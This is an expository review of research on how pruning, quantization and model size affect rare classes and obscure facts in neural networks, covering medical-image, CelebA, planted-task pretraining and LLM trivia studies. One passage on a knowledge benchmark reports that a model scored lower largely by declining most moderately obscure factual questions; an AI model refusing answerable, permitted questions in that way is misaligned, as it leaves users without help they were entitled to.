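Hooker and colleagues emphasize the 50% rise in false positives among men and link it to the scarcity of blond men in the training data. However, these false positives are men who are not blond, and the error rates imply that about 98% of the men in the test set were not blond. The rise is also less than half a percentage point in absolute terms.

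The results do not show that pruning hurt the rarest group, the blond men in the second row, the most. It added fewer errors for them than for blond women (5.3 percentage points versus 7.7), and the odds of a correct answer fell by 21% for blond men and 35% for blond women. Blond men fared worse only in relative terms, as accuracy for them fell from 37% to 32%, a loss of 14% of its original value, compared with 10% for blond women. Pruning did affect some groups more than others. For example, false positives doubled among men whom the dataset does not label as young, from 1.12% to 2.25%, but hardly changed among young men.

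### Rare diseases in medical images

Medical datasets offer a better test of the effect of training frequency because some diseases are hundreds of times more common than others. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them. In the chest X-ray dataset NIH-CXR-LT, 44,625 training images show no disease and 88 show pneumomediastinum (air trapped in the middle of the chest). In the skin image dataset ISIC-2019, the classes range from ordinary moles, with 10,944 images, to dermatofibromas (benign growths), with 203.

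The team tested two standard architectures, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at sparsity levels up to 95% in steps of 5%. Two of the four pruning methods, magnitude pruning and random pruning, removed weights from a trained disease classifier, which was not retrained. The other two, SNIP and GraSP, choose weights by their effect on training. The team applied them to a network trained only on everyday photographs, then trained the pruned network to classify diseases.

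For each disease, the team recorded the first sparsity at which average precision fell by at least 20% of its original value. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the network ranks images that show the disease above those that don't. This drop tended to take more pruning for common diseases than for rare ones, with all four pruning methods and on both datasets and both architectures.

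This agrees with an earlier study of magnitude pruning, *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (Holste, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which trained 30 networks on each of two chest X-ray datasets. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the sparsity at which performance on it first fell by 20% was 0.61 on one dataset and 0.93 on the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the diseases declined exactly in order from rarest to most common. Average performance did not fall significantly until sparsity reached 60–65%.

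Khalid and colleagues found individual classes that did not follow the trend, and SNIP occasionally improved a class at low or moderate sparsity. Random pruning damaged common and rare classes alike from the start. Holste and colleagues found that performance on emphysema and the much rarer pneumomediastinum declined more similarly than their frequencies would suggest. The two conditions often appear in the same X-ray, so the rare one may benefit from features the network learned for the common one.

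Both studies measure relative loss, which favours the finding because a fall in average precision from 0.10 to 0.08 reaches the 20% threshold, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 does not. Scores for rare diseases are also noisier. One class in the 2026 study has only 55 test images, so it could reach the threshold early by chance. The skin dataset has only eight classes, too few to firmly establish a correlation. Even so, the pattern recurs across datasets and methods, and it is the best evidence from image classifiers that low training frequency makes a class vulnerable to pruning.

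Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network builds many overlapping features for a common disease but only a few for a rare one, so pruning is more likely to remove a feature the rare disease depends on. They present this as a hypothesis and did not measure whether common diseases have more redundant features. Their experiments on mechanisms examined why heavy pruning spoils the heat maps that show which part of an image influenced a diagnosis. The hypothesis also fits only half of the pruning methods, because SNIP and GraSP removed weights before the network had learned any of the diseases. Results for those two methods show how well a network with fewer weights learns rare diseases, not what it forgets.

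*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for magnitude pruning. It analyses a simplified network that learns without labels, by matching related inputs, and proves that how strongly a neuron encodes a feature grows in proportion to the feature's frequency. Neurons devoted to rare features therefore have smaller weights, which magnitude pruning removes first. This provides the link missing from the earlier two-by-two matrix example, though the proof covers only one simple architecture.

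*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) finds that pruning does more damage to groups with larger gradients (a sign that the network has not fitted them well) and to groups closer to the boundary between one answer and another. This explanation does not depend on rarity. Rare groups may often have both properties, but difficult common groups may too.

### Separating rarity from noise

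An image can be hard for a network to classify because the training data contains few others of its kind, or because it is atypical, like a sculpture of a dog among photographs of dogs. It may also be ambiguous, with two equally reasonable labels, or mislabelled. Feldman's learner could not distinguish these cases. More examples of the same kind would help the network with a rare or atypical image, but they would not make a random wrong label predictable.

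In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021), D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues tried to tell mislabelled images from atypical ones, using training data in which they knew which were which. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images had shuffled labels, 20% were atypical and 60% were typical. In one version, "atypical" meant infrequent, so each atypical image appeared once and each typical image twice. In the other, it meant unlike the rest of the class.

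When D'souza and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, it gave low probability to the labels of both the atypical and the mislabelled images, and by the end of training the two groups were indistinguishable. They then added flipped and cropped copies of the images during training. The network became more confident about the atypical images, while most of the mislabelled ones remained among those it was least confident about. The two groups separated most clearly when the researchers added copies of only the 20% of images with the lowest confidence. They did no pruning, but their result shows why a list of low-confidence images, or of images that pruning affects, cannot by itself identify rare knowledge.

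Pruning can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which kind of example the network forgets. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) deliberately mislabelled between 15% and 60% of CIFAR-10 and trained a VGG-16 network on it. The unpruned network fitted the false labels almost as well as the true ones, with a gap in training loss of only 0.03–0.13. Pruning to the best sparsity removed some of what the network had memorized, which widened the gap to 1.38–2.97 and improved accuracy on new images.

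In the X-ray study, the disagreements seem less likely to be noise. The five rarest classes appeared 3 to 15 times as often among the images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed most. Six radiologists reviewed 240 images and fully agreed with the label on 55% of the disagreement images and 57.5% of the others. They also rated the disagreement images as somewhat harder to diagnose, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

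Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) removed rarity as a factor in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* by pruning networks trained on datasets with the same number of images in every class. Heavy pruning still widened the gap between strong and weak classes relative to overall accuracy. Falling accuracy alone would tend to widen that relative gap, but random pruning lowered accuracy without widening it. Pruning can therefore damage classes unevenly even when they are equally frequent, probably because some are harder than others.

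### When training or milder pruning removes the effect

The same experiments produced the opposite result at lower sparsity. When Good and colleagues removed about half the weights and then fine-tuned the network, the gap between strong and weak classes usually narrowed, and accuracy could also rise. Jin and colleagues found that mild pruning improved the fit to training examples, especially the hard, influential ones. They attributed this to the retraining that accompanies pruning, because the same training schedule gave similar accuracy when they removed no weights.

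Liao and colleagues used pruning to improve accuracy on rare classes. At each training step, they temporarily switched off the smallest neurons, which made the network do worse on rare features and so learn more from the examples containing them. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest, the accuracy gap between the most and least common classes shrank from 7.1 to 4.4 points. However, the finished network kept all its weights, so the method does not make a model smaller.

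The pruning method also matters. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic, and found that most of the damage to particular classes came from pruning each layer separately. Changing the method removed that part of the damage. The paper notes that this does not overturn the 2019 results, which came from much larger image networks whose first layer was left intact.

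*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) returned to CelebA with a longer training schedule and a pruning method that ranked weights across the whole network instead of within each layer. Networks that predicted 40 attributes at once were 90.4% accurate before pruning and 91.0% accurate after losing 90% of their weights. Removing up to about 90% of the weights hardly increased bias amplification, the extent to which a network exaggerates the link between an attribute and a group such as men. Bias grew more clearly above 95%. This measure differs from the error rates in the 2020 study, so the result doesn't directly contradict the figures for blond men. It does show that a network can lose most of its weights without becoming much more biased.

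Even as accuracy improved, the networks still predicted the less common value of an attribute, such as the presence of a rare feature, less often than it occurred. Unpruned networks predicted it about 90% as often as it occurred, and networks at 99.5% sparsity only 81% as often. Iofinova and colleagues then adjusted the cutoff for each attribute so that the network predicted it at the right overall rate. This almost eliminated bias amplification at sparsities up to 90%, which suggests that the pruned networks could still recognize many of the rarer cases but no longer scored them above the original cutoff.

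## Small language models and the rare tasks they never learn

Some of the pruned networks in the medical-image experiments did badly on rare diseases because they had never learned them well, not because they had forgotten them. Language models trained from scratch at different sizes allow a cleaner test of this failure, because researchers can count how often a fact appears in the training text or insert it themselves. These experiments measure training frequency, not how often anyone uses a behaviour after release, and none of them involves compressing a finished model.

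In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the main entity in a trivia question and the main entity in its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents matched and over 55% when about 10,000 did. On questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size, but so slowly that a model would need something like a quadrillion parameters to reach competitive accuracy.

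People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder. To test whether the number of matching documents affects accuracy, the team deleted every matching document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents and hardly at all on those with few, which the original model already answered badly.

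Model size also mattered for common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 matching documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version. A small model therefore does worse across the whole range, from rare facts to common ones. These results do not explain why it fails to learn a rare fact from the same documents a larger model learns it from.

### What a narrow network keeps

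Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard formula for a language model's prediction error:

loss = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *L*₀ is the error that no model can avoid. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves the middle one. With α at about 0.46, a model a tenth of the size has a middle term 2.9 times as large, however much text it reads. If the formula holds that far, some part of the data must stay out of the small model's reach.

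To find out which part, they analysed a simplified network that learns many tasks at once. Each task depends on several features of the input, and some features contribute more to the task than others. The network has to squeeze the input into *N* numbers (its width) that all the tasks share. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, defined as

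utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature

Suppose task A makes up 92% of the data and task B 8%, and each task has four features that contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. A's features then have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.102 and 0.058, and B's have utilities of 0.08, 0.02, 0.009 and 0.005.

| Width | Features of A kept | Features of B kept | Share of A captured | Share of B captured | Average, weighted by frequency |
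|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 100% | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 96% | 70% | 94% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

Cutting the width from 8 to 5 harms only the rare task, B, and barely changes the average. Cutting it to 4 then removes the fourth feature of the common task, A, while B's first feature remains until the width is cut to 3. A shrinking model can therefore lose the fine detail of a common task before the core of a rare one.

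The quanta model ranks whole skills by frequency, whereas this theorem ranks parts of skills by both their frequency and how much each contributes. The difference appeared in simulations with 32 tasks, in which the rarest tasks were also the most complex. Some networks learned a third feature of the rarest task before they learned finer features of more frequent ones. Training the narrow networks for ten times as long did not reduce their error on the tasks that did not fit.

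The theorem covers a linear network, in which every feature takes up a full dimension. In other networks, superposition can let rare features share dimensions, so the theorem may overstate how much capacity they need.

### Why the rare task does not stick

Each of these tasks was simple enough for the small networks to learn, so their failure came from having to learn all the tasks together. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single neuron and two tasks. The neuron's weights point in some direction, and the common task pulls them one way while the rare task pulls them at right angles to it. Let θ be the small angle by which the neuron has turned towards the rare task. Each training step on the common task multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, so after *G* such steps

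θ ≈ θ₀ × *e*^(−2η*G*)

With a learning rate of 0.01, the neuron keeps 82% of its progress on the rare task after ten training steps on the common task, but only 14% after a hundred. It learns a little from each rare example and loses most of it before the next one. When the researchers added a second neuron, each neuron specialised in one task, and the model retained the rare task.

Extra width also reduces the common tasks' influence on the network's weights. The updates these tasks cause are at most proportional to the square root of the signal in them that the network has not yet captured. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks well, they barely change its weights, so what it learns about rare tasks can accumulate.

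This mechanism operates only during training, which is one reason a rare task might take more weights to learn than to keep. Fine-tuning a model after pruning could bring the competition back.

### Planting rare tasks in pre-training

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real pre-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of text, using the architecture and public training code of OLMo, an open family of language models. They added examples of tasks that could not have appeared elsewhere in the training text.

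Each task uses 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by one label if the first has the lower number and by another if it does not. For instance, the label "pony" in "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower number than "analyze". In the addition task, two tokens are followed by a third whose number is the sum of the first two numbers, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs in each task and were tested on the other half to see whether they had worked out the hidden numbers or merely memorized examples.

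The planted examples ranged in frequency from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or from roughly a thousand in every training batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and did better on pairs they had not seen. On addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies went from memorizing examples to solving new ones.

The effect of size depended on how rare the task was. With ten to a hundred examples of the comparison task per batch, models improved at it as their general ability to predict text improved, and this relationship was the same at every size. Larger models just needed less data to reach the same level. With one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, each levelling off at a different error. This is the OLMo result that most closely matches the idea that a smaller model loses its rare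 behaviours first.

The spacing of the examples mattered as well as their frequency. In one set of runs, the researchers inserted *N* examples together every *N* batches, with *N* at 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100, which kept the overall frequency the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones raised the model's error on the task, as the forgetting account predicts.

Huang and colleagues also examined gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights, in the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task. A similarity of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. When a batch contained planted examples, its gradient had a similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02 to the best direction for learning the task in the one-billion-parameter model, and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million one. The gradient from ordinary text alone was almost unrelated to that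 direction in the one-billion model (0.00008 ± 0.02), but had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million model. They interpret the last figure as interference. The average is positive, though, so ordinary text on balance nudged the small model towards the task. If anything erased what the model had learned, it was probably the gradient's large swings from batch to batch.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not test larger models or models trained for much longer than usual. They also kept to frequencies at which OLMo learns natural tasks, and they varied only frequency because there is no good measure of how complex a natural task is. They propose competition during training as one of several causes, along with limits on what a small network can represent and how efficiently it uses data.

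### A minimum frequency for each model size

A model can learn almost nothing from a set of facts until their share of its training data passes a threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained Pythia models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people, much like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 10–25% of the text, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%.

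Longer training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the text, the team trained the model for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models filled their capacity after only 1,000 appearances of each biography, but they were trained on nothing else. When other text competes for the same capacity, a fact's share of the training text evidently matters more than how many times it appears.

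Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a well-trained model as if it spent each bit of capacity wherever that bit reduces the loss most. A bit spent on a fact reduces the loss in proportion to the fact's frequency. A bit spent on general web text helps less and less as the model grows, in proportion to 1/*M*^(α+1), where *M* is the model's capacity and α is the rate at which its loss on web text falls with size. A fact is worth storing only when its frequency is above the point where the two are equal:

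threshold frequency ∝ 1/*M*^(α+1)

They measured α at about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. To test this, they split 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, mixed them into web text at 1% of the total, and found the most common group on which each model's accuracy fell below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152. With that exponent, a model with ten times the parameters can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer, and halving a model's size raises the minimum frequency by a factor of 2.2. The facts that only the larger model learns are therefore those just above its minimum frequency.

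The jump is so sharp partly because every biography in the mixing experiments has the same format and frequency. Gu and colleagues expect a more gradual change with a varied source such as Wikipedia, since each kind of fact would have its own threshold. The effect is not limited to facts, as they found a similar jump when they mixed in examples of a small reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line between two points. They also tested three families of released models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2), using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for training frequency. The popularity a fact needed for a model to know it generally fell with model size along a power law, at a different rate in each family.

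### What released models know

Released models come in a wider range of sizes, but outsiders usually cannot see their training data. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They used the number of academic works on each topic as a proxy for how often it appeared in the training data. These counts ranged from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated service checked the 8,913 references the models returned. Because the first author co-founded that service, the other authors compared its ratings with those of human reviewers, who agreed with it on 94% of them.

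For 16 models that use all their parameters on every token, the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Model size alone accounted for 42% of the variation, and topic frequency added another 18 percentage points. Within single families the fit was tighter, at 74–94%, though two of the four families had only three models each.

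Under the formula, a model with a tenth of the parameters has its odds divided by about 4.4 on every topic, common or rare. A score of 0.90 on a common topic would drop to 0.67, and a score of 0.30 on a rare one to 0.09. The losses are almost the same in percentage points (23 and 21) but very different in relative terms (25% and 70%). So the curve fits the data reasonably well without the assumption that a smaller size does special damage to rare topics, but it cannot rule such damage out because it has no term that lets the effect of size vary with rarity.

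The references that models got right are more direct evidence about the long tail. Those from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those from the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less famous work. Models near the bottom of the size range gave the most familiar works in place of ones they couldn't recall. Eight of the nine political science references from a one-billion-parameter Llama were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

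DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, and both numbers are far outside the range of the data. The study is correlational, in English, and limited to one kind of fact. Larger models may also have had better training data, in which case the formula would overstate the effect of size.

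*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* covers more kinds of fact, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size accounted for 91% of the variation in overall accuracy, and each tenfold increase added about 16 percentage points. That average conceals large differences between tiers:

| Tier | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
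|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2.2 |

In this range of sizes, smaller models fall behind most on moderately obscure facts. Nearly every model can answer the first-tier questions and hardly any can answer those in the last tier, so size makes little difference at either end. The tiers are partly circular because the benchmark assigned questions to them using the results of six reference models of increasing size. A tier-4 question, for example, is by definition one that a 32-billion-parameter model missed and a 235-billion-parameter model got right. The benchmark also counts a refusal as a lack of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, largely because it declined to answer 85% of the tier-5 questions instead of 15%. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge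 probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the code did not score answers as the benchmark's paper described. The current version, released after this critique, changed the scoring and dropped 89 ambiguous or faulty questions.

A well-known subject can also have rare facts. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge without mentioning when it opened. In the probes, models correctly answered 73% of questions about the names of prominent institutions and places, but only 47% of questions about their founding or opening years. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

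### Whether data can stand in for size

Small models may miss rare facts because they see them too seldom, but Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more text would solve this, because increasing the data by a moderate factor such as five usually brings only small gains. Mixing in more sources may not help much either, because a fact that is rare in one collection of web text tends to be rare in others. When the researchers ranked trivia questions by the number of supporting documents in each of five separately collected datasets, the rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

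More data did help at a much smaller scale. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell correct from incorrect uses of rare English words. It compared eight designs of roughly 125 million parameters, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. The versions trained on more text did better on rare words even when those words appeared equally often in both training sets, presumably because they processed the surrounding sentences better. Models of that size trained on so little text probably have spare capacity, unlike the small models in the biography experiments. Algayres and colleagues say the combined effect of more data and larger models is still unclear.

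Once capacity is the limit, changing the training mixture works better than adding to it. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on web text and 1.28 million biographies, and it learned almost none of the biographies. When they removed three-quarters of them and gave the rest the same total share of the training text, accuracy rose to 24%, because each remaining person appeared four times as often. Keeping 56% raised accuracy to 40%, but at 62.5% each biography appeared too rarely to be learned, and accuracy fell to near zero. They also rewrote facts about real people from Wikipedia in a terse format, so that the same amount of text could repeat them more often, and the model learned up to 20 times as many of these facts.

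These remedies make the chosen facts less rare, but they displace something else. In the earlier example, when task B rises from 8% to 16% of the data, a network of width 3 keeps B's first feature but drops A's third. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may often be cheaper than building a larger model. This is a reasonable option for a developer who knows in advance which rare behaviours matter. It helps less with the long tail as a whole, because the developer cannot raise the share of everything at once.

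Better training methods have not changed this for facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month at a fixed size, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that relies more on reasoning, models of a fixed size improved by about 2 points a month. A small model from 2026 can therefore reason far better than one of the same size from 2023 without knowing a larger number of obscure facts.

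A model that can look facts up does not need to store them. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a model had a search system, its accuracy depended much less on how often a fact had appeared in training, although the search worked somewhat less well for rare facts.

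## Rare facts after quantization and pruning

Putting the relevant facts in the prompt also helps after pruning. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared how well pruned language models recall facts from their weights with how well they use information in the prompt. Removing more than about 30% of the weights damaged recall, but the models could still mostly use the prompt with 60–70% removed.

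### Remembering an answer and reading it

Jin and colleagues tested recall of facts separately from use of information in the prompt. In the closed-book test, the prompt contained only a question, such as who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*. The open-book test added a passage naming Jack Higgins as the author. A model could still answer from memory, so a third test used passages with made-up answers and counted only those answers as correct. The last test needed almost no knowledge of the world. The prompt listed 32 short rows of numbers, each with a label, and the model had to work out the rule and label a new row.

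They used four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, and recorded the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value:

| Test | Where the answer comes from | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Memory | 30–40% |
| Open-book | Memory or the passage | 50–60% |
| Made-up answers | The passage only | 70% |
| Learning a rule | The examples | 60–70% |

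Models tolerated more pruning on tests that depended less on memory. This result held when the researchers made the rows in the rule-learning test longer and the task much harder, so it was not simply because the test was too easy to fail. Models trained at different sizes showed the same pattern. In the OPT family, moving from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, but a model with 6.7 billion stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy on the open-book questions.

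Jin and colleagues conjecture that a model needs more weights to store more independent facts, whereas a small set of weights might handle many kinds of learning from the prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li's storage limits are consistent with the claim about facts.

The 30% threshold depends on the pruning method. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) used two methods to remove about 43% of the weights in Qwen3-8B. The unpruned model answered 50.56% of a set of factual questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 1.33% when they removed the four smallest weights in every group of eight, and to 25.16% when another language model chose how much to prune from each layer. The second method also used calibration data to pick the weights and did not have to follow the four-in-eight pattern, so the amount pruned from each layer may explain only part of the difference.

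These experiments compare stored information with supplied information, but they don't separate questions about famous novels from questions about forgotten ones. *Bits and Memories* (2026), which tested whether models could recite memorized passages word for word, doesn't separate well-known material from obscure material either. At full precision, the models got about 28 of 32 tokens right before the first mistake, but only about 12 with one type of 4-bit weights. Recitation declined faster than general ability in every quantized model. It is also a much stricter test, because one wrong token makes the whole passage count as a failure. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time will complete 32 tokens 72% of the time, but at 97% that falls to 38%.

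### Little-known facts at 4-bit precision

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that compressed models lose obscure facts first. Its main experiments round a model's activations to 4 bits and leave its weights unchanged.

Activations are hard to round accurately because a few are often far larger than the rest, and all the activations for one token share a scale with 15 permitted values. If the activations are (8, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2), the permitted values are about 1.14 apart, and rounding gives (8, 0, 0, 0), which loses every value except the outlier. Applying a rotation before rounding prevents this by mixing the activations together. One standard rotation turns them into (4.3, 4.0, 4.2, 3.5). Rounding these and reversing the rotation gives about (8.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3), so the small activations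 are kept, with moderate errors.

The study applied this kind of rotation to four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and asked each one 2,000 trivia questions without supporting text. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% and accuracy fell by 10–23% of its original value. Each model got 139–164 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 44–58 right that it had previously missed.

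For open-ended questions, this imbalance is weak evidence that knowledge was removed. Sathyanarayanan and Xu argue that it shows removal, since noise alone would have made gains and losses more even. But even noise that affected every answer equally would produce many more losses than gains, because a wrong answer to "Who wrote this novel?" can change to any other name, and most of those are wrong too. Gains are more likely on a multiple-choice exam, where a wrong answer that changes has a fair chance of landing on the right option, and Dutta and colleagues did find nearly equal gains and losses there.

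The models lost a larger share of obscure facts than of widely known ones. The researchers measured how obscure a fact was by how many of the other three models answered the same question correctly at full precision, not by how often the fact appeared in the training data. Each model lost 43–51% of its correct answers to questions that none of the others got right. On questions that all the others got right, three of the models lost only 6–9% of their correct answers, and the weakest, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 19%. Qwen3-1.7B's loss rate for obscure facts is uncertain because it correctly answered only 18 questions that none of the others got right.

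This comparison includes only answers that were correct before compression, so both groups start at 100%, and percentage-point loss and relative loss are the same. But this restriction introduces the selection problem described earlier, since an answer that only one of four models gets right may be a lucky guess.

To check this, Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured each model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the tokens of the correct answer, and compared obscure and well-known answers with similar confidence. Within each quarter of the confidence range, the models still lost 38–56% of the answers that no other model knew and 9–12% of those that all the others knew. In a statistical analysis that included both confidence and the number of other models that knew an answer, each additional model multiplied the odds of losing the answer by 0.46. The odds of losing an answer known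 to all three others were about a tenth of those for an answer known to none. After accounting for how many other models knew an answer, the model's own confidence added almost nothing to the prediction of whether it would be lost.

This comes close to separating rarity from thin margins, but the probability of the correct answer does not show how far it leads the runner-up. An answer with a probability of 40% is secure if the next best has 5% and fragile if the next best has 39%. The confidence measure also distinguished a model's right answers from its wrong ones only moderately well, so some of the apparent effect of obscurity could still come from thin margins that the measure missed.

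The researchers also tested whether rounding is particularly bad for obscure facts. They replaced the real rounding errors with two kinds of artificial error. One kept the size of every error but made its direction random. The other was ordinary bell-curve noise with the same overall power. These tests used a harsher setting than the one above, so the real error removed more answers:

| Type of error | Llama-3.2-3B, answers lost of 777 | Qwen3-1.7B, answers lost of 499 |
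|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | 227 | 211 |
| Same sizes, random directions | 242 | 226 |
| Bell-curve noise | 506 | 247 |

Bell-curve noise also removed obscure answers more often than well-known ones. Obscure facts therefore seem to be easier to lose in general, rather than especially sensitive to rounding. This supports the explanation that rare facts are vulnerable because they are weakly stored. Perplexity was also a poor measure of lost facts in this experiment. In Llama, it was almost the same with the real rounding error (8.84) as with the noise (8.94), although the noise removed more than twice as many answers.

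### Popular facts in 105 compressed models

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compressed three instruction-tuned models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B). They used four methods to quantize the weights to 4, 3 or 2 bits, and others to remove 30%, 50% or 70% of the individual weights, half the weights in a fixed pattern, or 5–25% of the layers. They did not train the pruned models further to repair the damage. The analysis covers 35 settings for each model, or 105 in total.

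Wu and colleagues took their questions from two collections. PopQA has about 14,000 questions about entities such as people and places, and measures each entity's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They divided its questions by popularity into equal thirds, called head, middle and tail. Head-to-Tail has 18,171 questions on films, books, academic work and general knowledge, with similar groups based on signals such as web traffic and ratings.

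For each group, the researchers divided accuracy after compression by accuracy before. They called this share retention. They then subtracted the retention for all questions together:

relative shift of a group = 100 × (retention of the group − overall retention)

If a model keeps 80% of its tail accuracy and 60% of its overall accuracy, the tail has a shift of +20 points. On PopQA, the tail usually did better than average by this measure, and the difference grew with heavier compression:

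| Compression | Shift for the tail | Shift for the head |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, three standard methods | Within 5.3 points of zero | Within 5.3 points of zero |
| 50% of individual weights removed | +16.5 to +28.4 | −1.3 to −13.8 |
| Half the weights removed in a fixed pattern | +22.7 to +39.5 | −3.6 to −14.4 |

In Gemma, the gap between tail and head reached about 53 points with a method that removed whole layers and with another that removed 70% of the individual weights. The fourth quantization method, AQLM, was also less even than the others, with a tail shift of +22.0 in Llama at 4 bits.

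The models still answered head questions more accurately than tail questions at most settings where they worked at all. Wu and colleagues claim that the models lost a larger share of their popular knowledge than of their rare knowledge, but they do not offer a cause.

They also counted losses answer by answer, as Sathyanarayanan and Xu did. Their formula for this divides lost answers by all the questions in a group. However, they report loss rates of up to 99% on PopQA for Llama, which answered only 26% of its questions correctly to begin with, so they must have divided by the answers that were originally correct. The two ways of measuring loss give noticeably different results:

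| Result | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Tail kept a larger share of its accuracy than head | 104 of 105 settings | 82 of 105 |
| Head lost a larger share of its correct answers than tail | 93 of 105 | 48 of 105 |

On Head-to-Tail, the answer-by-answer count shows no consistent disadvantage for popular facts.

### What could explain the conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from how loss is measured. Retention reflects the answers a model gains as well as those it loses, and gains raise a low score proportionally more. Suppose a model answers 46% of head questions and 16% of tail questions correctly. Compression removes 40% of the correct answers in each group and corrects 3% of the wrong ones. Head accuracy falls to 29.2% and tail accuracy to 12.1%, so retention is 64% for the head and 76% for the tail, even though both groups lost correct answers at the same rate. The 3% gain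 is realistic, since the models in Sathyanarayanan and Xu's experiment gained about 3–5% of the answers they had previously got wrong.

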